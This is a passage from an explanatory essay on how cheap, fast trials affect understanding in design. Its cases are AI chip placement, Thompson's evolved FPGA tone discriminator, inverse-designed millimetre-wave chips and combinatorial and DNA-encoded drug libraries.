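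Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method from the published description and Google's released code. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually did better than Google's method, as did a commercial tool. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics, unlike the original team, hadn't first trained the system on other chips and had given it much less computing power.

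Both complaints have some merit. A test of the system without its prior training isn't a test of the system that Google used. But Google trained the system on private chip designs, so outsiders couldn't repeat the original comparison. Google's decision to manufacture the layouts shows that they were good enough, but not that they beat what other methods would have found.

Engineers could verify each layout even though they couldn't agree on whether the method that produced it was the best one. Moving a memory block doesn't change the chip's logic, and engineers check the finished layout for timing and manufacturing faults regardless of who or what placed the blocks. Nobody in this dispute argued that the layouts were unsafe because people couldn't explain them.

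### Agents that write the description

Unlike PrefixRL and AlphaChip, which changed parts of a chip that engineers rarely read, some AI systems write the readable part. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. It found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit and rewrote the Verilog to remove them. The change passed Google's verification, and the company included it in a forthcoming AI processor. Although a search found this improvement, Google's designers could read the change because it was written in Verilog.

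Most engineers use AI for smaller jobs. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of respondents reported using some form of it in verification beyond trial projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work (Siemens EDA, *AI in Functional Verification*, 2026). The leading uses included writing tests, debugging, and finding the root causes of failures. So engineers are using inexpensive AI tools partly to explain their designs, which might ease the shortage of analyst time. Respondents also named trust or explainability among the main barriers to using AI more.

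The start-up Verkor has gone furthest in handing the whole design job to an agent. *Design Conductor* (2026) reports that Verkor's agent designed a complete processor in 12 hours, from a 219-word list of requirements to a finished layout. The layout was for ASAP7, a model of a manufacturing process that universities use for research and no factory runs, so the processor has been simulated but has not gone through the most expensive trial, manufacturing.

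An equivalence checker could prove that this processor's gates match the Verilog that the agent wrote, but not that the Verilog matches what the customer wanted, because the 219-word list leaves most of the decisions open. The processor was an easy case because engineers can test it against RISC-V, a public standard that specifies in detail what each instruction must do. For a new kind of chip with no such standard, someone would have to read the agent's code or write a much longer list.

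## A circuit evolved on a real chip in 1996

Nvidia's search could regroup an adder's columns in many ways, but only into circuits that added correctly. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a search with no such restriction, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. His computer filled one corner of a programmable chip with random settings, measured what each version did, and bred new versions from the best. Within three weeks he had a circuit that did its job perfectly, but he couldn't explain how it worked.

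The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Its input was a square wave at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and its output had to be a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the wave or a few external components to filter it, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible without them. Each cell of the chip reacts in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

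### Breeding the circuit

The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of it. Eighteen bits set what each cell computed and how it connected to its four neighbours, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit, giving about 10^542 possible settings. None of them could damage the chip, so the computer could load any candidate without checking it first.

The search was a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates breeding:

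1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage during each burst.
3. It scored each circuit on how much the output differed between the two tones.
4. It copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. It usually spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.
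5. It went back to step 2 with the new generation.

Apart from a constant factor, the score was

|k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

The bars mean that the sign didn't matter, so a circuit could give the high output for either tone.

Each test took five seconds. Thompson ran about 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests, which took about 14 and a half days without a break. He worked on another project in the meantime and wrote that the run "consumed no human time".

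Thompson did put thought into the setup, but mostly into how to score a circuit and hardly at all into how one might work. In earlier attempts he had scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1, and those attempts failed. This kind of search needs a score that reflects very small improvements. When k₁ equaled k₂, the search also got stuck on useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output, because the equipment measured the two tones slightly differently. Thompson set the constants about 0.7% apart so that such circuits scored zero.

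The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied the input. By generation 1,100, its output held steady for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 1,400 the leading circuits had lost that behaviour and produced very strange waveforms. Thompson wrote that the waveforms of generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked perfect at generation 3,500, though stray spikes remained until around generation 4,100.

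### Cells connected to nothing

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which ruled out about half of the circuit. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score did not drop, the cell stayed fixed. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary.

A few of those 32 cells had no connecting path to the output. Holding the ones in the top-left corner at a constant value caused slight problems, such as stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used the result it computed. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

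His tests also showed that engineers who ablate parts one at a time can wrongly conclude that each is idle. Some of the top-left cells mattered so little that the program couldn't detect the effect of holding any one cell's output constant, but doing this to all of them noticeably worsened the circuit's performance. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the occasional spike.

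### The rules the search ignored

A logic gate is a small group of transistors with very high amplification, so its output normally swings to its highest or lowest voltage. Engineers can treat that output as a 0 or a 1 only if they follow certain rules. The most basic rule is that a gate's output may affect its own input only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every gate has time to settle.

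Thompson saw these rules as part of a general strategy in which engineers split a system into parts, restrict how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at each level. Without such restrictions, they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit at once. The restrictions rule out much of what a chip can physically do, but they let engineers reason about the rest.

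Thompson's score did not reward a circuit for following the rules. The winning circuit had no clock and many feedback loops, and it used logic gates as analogue components. It is a very clear example of the tangled designs that Flint expects from a search that rewards only performance.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later gave arguments for and against restricting such a search to conventional circuits. A restricted search covers a smaller space, engineers already know that some designs in it will work, and they can analyse the winner by standard methods. But better circuits may lie outside that space. Conventional layouts come from top-down planning and may be hard to improve by small random changes. Conventional practice is also a poor guide to problems it already handles badly.

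They also pointed out that even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, which a five-second trial would not reveal.

Thompson thought that a human designer would have needed much more silicon for the same job, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. He didn't test this against a human design, so the benefit of ignoring the rules is less certain than the drawbacks.

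### Explaining most of it

In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published the results of a long attempt to explain the circuit. They redrew it as an ordinary logic diagram and found that it had three parts. Whenever the input went high, the first two parts settled within 20 nanoseconds and then did not change until the input dropped. The third part, a loop that held the output, did not change while the input was high either. The input stays high for 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and for 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the circuit gave the right answer, so it was somehow responding to how long the input had been high, even though none of the three parts had changed for almost all that time.

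They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. Internal signals they routed off the chip showed no activity, and a detector they built for very brief pulses found none. A computer simulation of the circuit never worked, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips.

They made more progress by going back through the saved generations to the first circuit that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. The first part of the final circuit did something similar, and the other two parts turned the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady output. The unconnected cells lay along the path of these signals and adjusted their timing.

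Thompson and Layzell never established how the pulse's length affected the start of the oscillation. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. They understood a good deal by the what-if test, because they could predict what changing a connection's timing would do. But they didn't know what stored the pulse's length, so they had little basis for predicting which other chips the circuit would work on.

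The two researchers did settle whether the circuit was likely to fail suddenly. Every pulse returned the whole circuit to the same logic state, so a fault could hardly build up over time. Their explanation was incomplete, but it answered this safety question better than any practical amount of testing could have. Producing it took both researchers and most of the methods they could think of, whereas the search had needed none of Thompson's time while it ran.

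### Warm chips and other chips

The circuit was less fragile than later accounts often claim. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes it as working "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab". Thompson reported that the chip's casing stayed within five degrees of about 31°C during the run, and that the circuit worked perfectly across that whole range. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening and the chip cooled to 23.5°C, the 1 kHz tone caused similar errors. The circuit could measure time only by the physical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

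Thompson also loaded the final generation into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another of the 50 came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Performance had fully recovered after 100 more generations, or about seven hours at five seconds a test. The original best circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

A manufacturer needs one file that works on every copy of a chip. If each copy needed seven more hours of evolution, one test rig could adapt only about 1,250 chips a year.

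Thompson proposed to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run side by side, so the search would take no longer, but a run of the same length would need 2.5 million tests instead of 250,000, and a heat pump for each chip. He warned that this might not succeed, since no set of ten covers every combination of conditions. He later built such an apparatus and called it the Evolvatron. His original trials had needed less testing and equipment partly because they measured each candidate on only one corner of one chip in one room.

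### What became of the method

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, say this kind of work ended because researchers lost the equipment for it. Xilinx discontinued the chip soon after the 1996 experiment, and manufacturers stopped publishing what each bit of a configuration file did, so researchers could no longer evolve the files directly.

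Researchers who evolved ordinary digital circuits struggled with scale instead. Vasicek (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming*, writes that the largest such circuits evolved directly in the field's first two decades had tens of gates and about 20 inputs, while industry's tools handled thousands of gates and hundreds of inputs. Going from a 4-bit multiplier to a 5-bit one roughly doubled the number of gates but took more than 170 times as many trials, each about four times as long, for a total of nearly 700 times the work. Fast trials don't help much when the number required grows this quickly.

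Equipment and scale both mattered, but fragility was probably the more basic obstacle for circuits like Thompson's. Whitley and colleagues themselves say that most researchers evolve circuits in simulation because manufacturers need designs that don't depend on a particular device. If manufacturers could have sold such circuits, some of them would have had a reason to keep making an open chip.

Hobbyists and researchers have since worked out the file format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, and Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve an oscillator. They loaded the evolved circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It didn't work on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, though it recovered when the chip cooled. For comparison, they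 had also designed a simple oscillator by hand, which had no clock either. It ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of each other.

This dependence on one device also makes the search slower. Loading a candidate takes about 3.5 seconds, and researchers can't share the work among several chips if each chip gives a different result. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a method that loads candidates more than 130 times faster, and describes using it to evolve a tone discriminator again. *Evolution in Materio* describes a tone discriminator evolved in liquid crystal instead of a silicon chip, though some attempts failed.

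Thompson's experiment partly supports the claim that cheap trials lead to designs nobody understands. He ran a quarter of a million trials, which would have been far too expensive on custom chips, and got a circuit he could not fully explain. It was opaque because he combined cheap trials with a search space that had almost no rules. PrefixRL also ran a great many cheap trials, but its adders still had to follow the rules of arithmetic.

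The simple version of the claim also implies that industry would have adopted such designs. It didn't, even though thousands of engineers had programmable chips on their desks, because customers needed circuits that worked on every chip and these didn't. This is only partly reassuring, because manufacturers were put off by the circuits' fragility, which they could easily detect. They might well have accepted an equally opaque circuit that worked on every chip.

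Evolved digital circuits later became competitive, under much stricter rules. Vasicek describes a method that starts from a working circuit, makes small random changes, and uses formal verification to reject any version that computes something different. On 100 real circuits, the largest with 16,158 gates, it removed an average of 34% of the gates in 15 minutes per circuit. On average, more than 180 candidates failed the check for every one that passed.

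## Radio chips designed by machine search

Vasicek's method checks digital circuits by proof, but engineers can't check the metal shapes on a radio chip that way. They have to calculate or measure what each shape does. For decades this was so slow that they used only a few familiar shapes. Since about 2022, researchers have been replacing some of these with patterns that look like QR codes.

At millimetre-wave frequencies, roughly 30 to 300 GHz, a signal's wavelength on a chip is a few millimetres or less. A piece of metal that would act as a simple wire at lower frequencies now delays the signal, reflects some of it and interferes with nearby pieces. Engineers use these effects to make filters, splitters and antennas, and to carry power between transistors.

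They describe a shape by its scattering parameters. If a wave of amplitude 1 enters at port 1, S11 is the amplitude that comes back out of port 1 and S21 is the amplitude that leaves at port 2. For a shape with two ports that wastes no energy,

|S11|² + |S21|² = 1

so the shape reflects whatever it doesn't pass. A filter for 60 GHz should have |S21| close to 1 around 60 GHz and close to 0 elsewhere.

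To find these numbers for an unfamiliar shape, a computer has to solve Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, throughout the metal and the material around it. Designers save time by starting from templates. One template is a side branch a quarter of a wavelength long with an open end. A wave that enters it travels half a wavelength there and back, so it returns exactly out of step with the incoming wave and cancels it. The branch blocks signals near one frequency, f, and its length is

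L = c / (4f√ε)

where c is the speed of light and ε, about 4 for the glass on a chip, measures how much the insulator slows the wave. For 60 GHz the branch is about 0.63 mm long. To block 80 GHz instead, an engineer makes it a quarter shorter.

Real designs combine several templates that disturb one another. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an early paper from Kaushik Sengupta's Princeton group, reports that designers usually pick an arrangement of standard parts and then adjust it by slow parameter sweeps, improvised algorithms or experience. Sengupta has called the field a "dark art". The conventional method, too, relied partly on habits that nobody could fully justify.

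### From a target to a shape

In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a way to work backwards, from the scattering parameters they wanted to a shape that produces them. Engineers call this inverse design. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* gives the steps:

1. The researchers divided a square of chip into pixels, each either metal or empty. The grids ranged from 10 by 10 pixels, for a square 200 micrometres wide, to 25 by 25 pixels, for one 500 micrometres wide.
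2. They simulated example shapes and trained a neural network to predict a shape's scattering parameters from its picture. Each size had its own network.
3. The computer generated 4,000 random shapes, and the network predicted what each would do.
4. A genetic algorithm, the type of program Thompson used, kept the shapes closest to the target and altered them at random to make a new pool of 4,000. It repeated this over many rounds.
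5. The researchers had a handful of the winners manufactured and measured them.

The finished chips performed much as the networks had predicted. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports that in the group's more recent work, the AI picks out promising layouts and engineers verify them before manufacture. It also reports that the manufactured circuits matched the work of experienced engineers and sometimes beat it. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, summarising an article by Sengupta, makes the stronger claim that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

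### Which trials became cheap

Designing a 300-micrometre square took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods, so the search was about 5,000 times faster. If the search went through ten pools, or 40,000 shapes, each evaluation took about nine milliseconds, compared with 45 seconds for a full simulator that would have taken 21 days to evaluate the same shapes.

Training the network also takes computation, because every training example needs a full simulation. The researchers run these simulations in advance, so the network saves computation overall only if they use it many times.

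Manufacturing stayed expensive, at $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimetre of chip area, according to *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026). One 300-micrometre square would therefore cost $450 to $18,000 in area alone, and a single pool of 4,000 would cost $1.8 million to $72 million. The Princeton team could afford to search only in simulation, and manufactured chips as a check.

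Selecting the designs in simulation probably helped them work outside the laboratory. Thompson's winning design came to depend on the peculiarities of one real chip. A shape selected in simulation can't depend on such peculiarities, because the simulator doesn't include them. It may still exploit errors in the simulator or the network, but testing a few manufactured samples will often reveal those errors.

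### "Humans cannot really understand them"

Sengupta's most repeated remark in press reports was about the shapes. The Engineer, a trade magazine, quoted him as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Futurism then reported that the researchers were not entirely sure how the chips worked. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, co-author Uday Khankhoje made the weaker claim that the devices "run counter to the usual rules of thumb".

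The physics of these shapes is understood. They obey Maxwell's equations like any other metal, and a full simulation of a design shows where the current flows at each frequency. Thompson and Layzell could not study their evolved circuit this way because their simulation of it never worked.

The engineers lack a short explanation like the formula for the quarter-wave branch. An engineer with that formula can predict the effect of a change, use the idea on another chip, and see which part to alter if the filter blocks the wrong frequency. In a grid of 15 by 15 pixels, there may be no separate part that does the blocking. The behaviour comes from 225 pixels acting together, and the only full account of it may be the simulation. A designer can answer nearly any what-if question about such a shape with a computer, but very few without one. Sengupta's remark is fair if "understand" means having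 an explanation that a person can apply to other designs.

Fast trials should help engineers understand these designs. At nine milliseconds per trial, they could use the network to test the effect of flipping every pixel in two seconds, and every one of the 25,200 pairs in about four minutes. Testing pairs matters because, as Thompson found, removing parts one at a time can make important ones seem to do nothing. But somebody would still have to find a pattern in the 25,200 effects to produce a short explanation.

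### The same result without a neural network

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California got equally puzzling shapes without a neural network. Chenna's program starts with a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes pixels of metal at random. After each change it runs a full simulation, and it keeps the change only if the circuit improves. The program works on up to seven layers of metal, while the earlier Princeton work used one. Gruet reports that one component has 10^324 possible layouts, and that by Chenna's calculation it would take several decades to generate the data to train a network.

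Tower Semiconductor has manufactured Chenna's chips, and his power amplifiers reached efficiencies above 30%. "At this point, we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work," he told Gruet. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, can't explain why they beat anything he could design himself. That is harder to explain than how one shape works, because the explanation also has to cover the shapes a good designer would have tried instead.

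Like Thompson's experiment, both projects combined a nearly unrestricted grid with a score based on performance. Chenna's trials weren't especially quick, since each needed a full simulation, but the search only had to be faster than engineers. His searches take from days to two weeks, while expert teams need six months to a year.

His method might also make explanation easier. Each run changes a shape that engineers understand into one they don't, in small steps that a computer can save. Engineers could go back through these steps, as Thompson and Layzell did with their saved generations, and look for where a spiral stops behaving like a spiral.

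### Faulty winners

The Engineer reports that the AI can "hallucinate" elements that don't work, and Sengupta said human designers still have to correct such faults.

A search that relies on predictions tends to pick designs whose predicted scores are too high. Suppose 4,000 shapes are equally good and the network's errors are random and follow a bell curve. The best predicted score will then be too high by about 3.6 standard deviations of the error. Searching more shapes increases this overestimate.

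*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) reports a related problem in circuit boards. The surrogate's scores agreed poorly with full simulation, especially among the best designs and for designs unlike the training examples. Some of the disagreement among the best designs is unavoidable, because small errors can change the ranking of nearly equal designs. The paper's method uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a layout step by step, and brings back the slow simulator at selected steps to compare several candidates. The model then continues from the best one. This makes the search more reliable, but the trials that use the simulator are slow again.

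*Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes another diffusion method, which produces candidate designs in seconds. Their predicted scattering parameters missed the targets by 0.77 decibels on average, or about 19% in power. The standard deviation was 1.28 decibels, so some designs missed by much more. The researchers built two designs as a check, one of which replaced a standard filter whose gaps broke the manufacturing rules.

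Engineers can check a finished metal shape fairly well even without a short explanation of how it works. It contains no transistors, so its scattering parameters at a given frequency describe everything it does to signals at its ports, and an instrument can measure them across a wide band. A complete amplifier is riskier because it can oscillate at a frequency far from its working band if the metal reflects signals badly there, and a score that covers only the working band won't penalise this. Engineers need to know which frequencies the score left out, even if they can't explain the shape.

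Repairs are harder. If a chip misses its target, its designers can run the search again, but that won't help if the cause is something in the factory that the simulator leaves out. They then have to find the fault in a shape with no recognisable parts.

### What the designer still does

According to Electronics For You, engineers still choose the circuit's architecture and decide how its parts connect, while the AI draws the metal. This division may not last; *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), also from the Princeton group, describes a system that also chooses the circuit and its component values, taking a specification to a layout ready for the factory. The group made and measured chips to test it. Hashemi expects the industry will eventually need far fewer human designers.

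Public money has supported this work, though not steadily. In May 2025 Natcast (2025), a non-profit set up to run the US national semiconductor centre, announced three 30-month awards of $9–10 million each. Princeton's project was to build a complete route from specification to layout and look for "non-intuitive" designs. The University of Texas at Austin, which won another award, also wanted to reduce the experience designers need, according to its Cockrell School of Engineering. That would let more people design chips, but Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of change to leave fewer experts able to check the work.

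The Commerce Department declared in August 2025 that the previous administration had created Natcast illegally. Bonette (2025) reported in *Grant Uncertainty Continues to Impact Research at Princeton* that Sengupta received a stop-work order three weeks after Princeton announced its project. In September, Sengupta called the project's future uncertain, though his laboratory's more general research continued. A Princeton thesis, *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), presents an open-source program that combines a surrogate model with a genetic algorithm, so other groups can try the method without building it from scratch.

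### Shapes that people can read

The Princeton researchers now let engineers choose how far a layout may depart from traditional designs. Electronics For You describes one mode that aims for maximum performance and another that produces more traditional layouts, which are easier to analyse and debug. Easy experimentation therefore doesn't force a team to accept a design it can't understand. Comparing the two modes on the same task would show how much performance a team gives up for a more readable layout.

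Language models offer another way to keep designs readable. *TACS-RF* (2026) describes an agent that designs radio circuits by operating standard design tools. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) reports that most systems of this kind that handle the metal only adjust the dimensions of standard templates. Engineers can therefore still recognise the parts.

That paper attempts the harder task of explaining the pixelated shapes themselves. It tests whether a language model can work out a shape's equivalent circuit, a small network of ordinary components that behaves the same way at the ports. The model then has to use that circuit to repair a failing design with a few small edits, and a full simulation checks the result. This is a much better test than asking for a description, because a plausible but false account would seldom lead to the right edit. But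 even a correct equivalent circuit may fit only one shape over one range of frequencies. To replace the quarter-wave formula, engineers would need a rule that also worked for shapes new to the model.

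## Drug chemistry after compounds became cheap to make

Drug companies have always depended on trials because nobody can simulate everything a new molecule will do in a patient, whereas radio engineers know the equations that govern a new shape and can simulate it before anyone makes it. Drug companies have changed how they choose what to try twice since the 1970s, first because biologists learned more about disease and then because compounds became cheap to make.

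For much of the twentieth century, chemists tested whatever their company had in its collection, which might include dyes, plant extracts, soil microbes and leftovers from old projects. They gave these to sick animals or put them on bacteria, and followed up the few that worked.

Starting in the 1970s and 1980s, biologists could identify and purify many more of the proteins involved in disease. Chemists could then pick one protein as a target, study its structure and design a molecule to fit it. They made each new compound separately, for about $7,500, so they made only molecules that looked promising as designs.

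In the 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, which makes compounds in bulk from a common set of parts, cut the cost of making each one to between $1 and $10. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that the number of compounds one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. In the earlier toy calculation, a price drop this large was enough to make study a waste of money.

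### Making 27 compounds in nine reactions

The Hungarian chemist Árpád Furka described the main method, split-and-mix, in a document that he had notarised in 1982. It builds molecules on tiny beads. With three building blocks, A, B and C, it goes like this:

1. Divide the beads into three portions and attach A to the first, B to the second and C to the third. This gives three compounds.
2. Mix all the beads, divide them into three portions again, and attach A, B or C. Each portion now contains beads of all three earlier kinds, so there are nine compounds.
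3. Mix, divide and attach once more. There are now 27 compounds.

Each round takes three reactions, so making the 27 compounds takes nine. Making them one at a time would take 81. With 1,000 building blocks, three rounds take 3,000 reactions and can produce a billion compounds.

Each bead carries only one compound, because it was in only one portion in each round. But the beads end up mixed together, and nobody can tell by looking which compound is on which bead. Furka's first solution was to test the three final portions before mixing them. The most active portion shows which block came last, say B. The chemist then attaches B to saved samples from the second round and tests those to find the middle block, then finds the first block the same way. This takes nine tests instead of 27 because, as with the burglar's clicking safe, each part can be found separately. The method can pick the wrong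 block, because a portion with several weak compounds may seem more active than one with a single strong compound.

Other chemists attached tags to the beads to record each bead's route. The example needs only two tags per round. The first alone means A, the second alone means B, and both together mean C. A bead with tags 1, 3, 4 and 6 therefore carries A, then C, then B. Eighteen such tags can distinguish about 262,000 combinations.

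### The glaucoma project

The American company Pharmacopeia used tagged beads to look for a treatment for glaucoma, a disease in which high pressure can damage the eye. It targeted carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps produce the fluid in the eye. *Binary encoded small-molecule libraries in drug discovery and optimization* describes the method. Light released the compounds from the beads so that chemists could test them in solution, and a chemical reaction later released the tags.

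In their 1998 paper, Thomke, von Hippel and Franke compared the project with a conventional one. Nobody carried out the conventional project, so the second column contains estimates by people in the industry. The last row is derived from the others.

| | Pharmacopeia | Conventional project (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds made | About 9,000 | 3,750 |
| Time | 3.5 months | 5 years |
| Cost | $167,000 | $18.75 million |
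| Cost per compound | About $19 | $5,000 |

Each compound cost about 1/270 as much, but the team made only 2.4 times as many. For $18.75 million it could have made about a million compounds. If the estimate is roughly right, the team took most of the benefit of cheap trials as savings in money and time, and only a little as extra searching.

Thomke and his co-authors also wrote that chemists needed less knowledge of the target's structure with this method than with rational design. A designer has to know the shape of the enzyme's pocket, while a screener needs only a supply of the enzyme and a way to tell whether it has stopped working. This is direct evidence for the second link in the claim, that teams with cheap trials reason less beforehand. However, Thomke and his co-authors were describing what the method requires, and did not measure how much thinking the chemists did.

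The third link, from less reasoning to less understanding, looks weak in this case. After the first screen produced some lead compounds (starting points for a drug), the chemists built a smaller library around them. They used it to work out which features of a molecule made it block the enzyme, and which made it block one version of the enzyme rather than another. This is much like ablation, and the chemists could afford it because compounds were cheap to make.

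The chemists could also draw on a good deal of existing theory. Sulfonamides, a family of sulphur compounds, bind to a zinc ion in the enzyme's pocket. They do this so predictably that researchers use a related enzyme to test new screening methods, according to *Barcode-free hit discovery from massive libraries*. In that work, chemists screened half a million compounds and counted how often each building block appeared among those that bound. A sulfonamide block stood out, as chemists familiar with the enzyme would have expected. On a less familiar target, the same count could help chemists begin to explain why certain compounds bind.

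Merck had tried the opposite approach on carbonic anhydrase, designing a drug from the enzyme's structure. McKeever writes in *Early Days of Structure-Based Drug Design, the Trusopt Story* that powerful and specific inhibitors of the enzyme already existed. The company needed one that it could bottle safely and deliver straight to the eye, and that patients would find easy to use. The result was the eye drop Trusopt. However cheap it is, a screen that measures only how well compounds block the enzyme can't show which would make a good eye drop.

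### Why the libraries disappointed

Combinatorial chemistry did not deliver what Furka (2021), in *Combinatorial technology revitalized by DNA‐encoding*, calls the "expected cornucopia of new drugs". David Newman and Gordon Cragg, who track where drugs come from, could find only one drug approved by mid-2006 that had started in a combinatorial library, the cancer drug sorafenib. But chemists had used the method to improve many drugs that started elsewhere.

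Furka partly blames the use of mixtures, because chemists had to work out which component was active. The compounds were also too similar. As *‘Chemistry at the speed of sound’* explains, a combinatorial library combines all the available building blocks around one central structure. A million compounds made this way may cover a smaller range of chemistry than a few thousand chosen for variety. Each added block also makes a molecule heavier, and the gut often absorbs large molecules poorly.

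Chemists therefore went back to smaller, more carefully designed sets of compounds, chosen for their variety and for properties such as size and solubility. They were again using theory before the trials, but to decide which trials were worth running rather than to design each molecule for its target. Theory was no less useful after the price fell, because there are far more possible molecules than anyone could make, even at $1 each.

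Enthusiasm for cheap compounds also helped draw companies away from a proven source of drugs. *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* recounts that many large companies closed their natural-product programmes in the 1990s and early 2000s, and disbanded or sold their collections of extracts. The promise of synthetic libraries was one reason, but the companies' screens also kept finding the same substances, and complicated natural molecules were hard to make. These programmes had produced treatments for infections, cancer and high cholesterol, and companies gave them up before the new libraries had proved useful.

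### Tags made of DNA

DNA-encoded libraries revived split-and-mix with a better tag. Each time chemists add a building block to a molecule, they also attach a short piece of DNA, so the finished sequence records how they made the molecule. They mix the whole library with a purified target protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick, then copy and read the DNA on what remains. They no longer need to separate the compounds or use beads.

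Furka cites a cost of $400 million to $2 billion for making and screening a million compounds conventionally, or roughly $1,100 per compound. The cited cost of a DNA-encoded library of 800 million compounds is about $150,000 in materials, or some $0.0002 each. The second figure leaves out the chemists' wages, so the comparison exaggerates the difference a little, but no plausible wage bill would close a gap of more than a millionfold.

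Screening DNA-encoded libraries is an established method in 2026. *On-DNA photochemical methods for expanding DNA-encoded library (DEL) chemical space* describes screening millions to billions of compounds in a single experiment. *Expansion of DNA-Encoded Library Hits Using Generative Chemistry and Ultra-Large Compound Catalogs* reports that many drug companies depend on these libraries and that they find starting compounds at least as well as conventional screening. Some of these compounds have led to drugs tested in patients. An early one, from GSK, blocks a protein involved in inflammation. Charles River's *1 in 800 Million* traces it to a library of 800 million compounds.

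DNA tags still restrict which reactions chemists can use. Schaub, Lessing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward the Chemoenzymatic Synthesis of DNA-Encoded Libraries* that many reactions destroy DNA, and that chemists can't remove the by-products of a reaction that goes wrong. If a reaction fails on some molecules, their tags describe a compound that isn't there. In *Integration of palladium-catalyzed C–N coupling into self-encoded libraries*, van der Nol, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by leaving out the DNA and identifying each compound directly with a mass spectrometer.

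Designed libraries have returned here too. Smaller DNA-encoded libraries aimed at one family of proteins have also worked very well. In *Design and synthesis of a chemically diverse, lead-like DNA-encoded library*, Taylor, Roper and colleagues (2025) made libraries of 300,000 and 3 million compounds, chosen for variety and for properties that suit the start of a drug project. They had no need to keep the libraries small to save money, since a few hundred million more compounds would have cost little extra.

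### Where approved drugs came from

If cheap screening against targets has changed drug discovery, the change might show up in the drugs that regulators approve. Three counts of how those drugs were discovered differ widely. They distinguish target-based discovery, which starts from a chosen protein, from phenotypic discovery, in which scientists look for a useful effect in cells or animals without needing to know its cause.

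Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, studied drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1999 and 2008, focusing on first-in-class drugs, which work in a new way. Researchers at the drug company Novartis later counted first-in-class approvals up to 2013. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents to trace the origins of all approved drugs.

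| | Drugs counted | Approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony | First-in-class small molecules | 1999–2008 | 28 phenotypic, 17 target-based |
| Novartis researchers | All first-in-class drugs | 1999–2013 | 78 of 113 target-based |
| Sadri | All small-molecule drugs | Any year | 9.4% from target-based assays |

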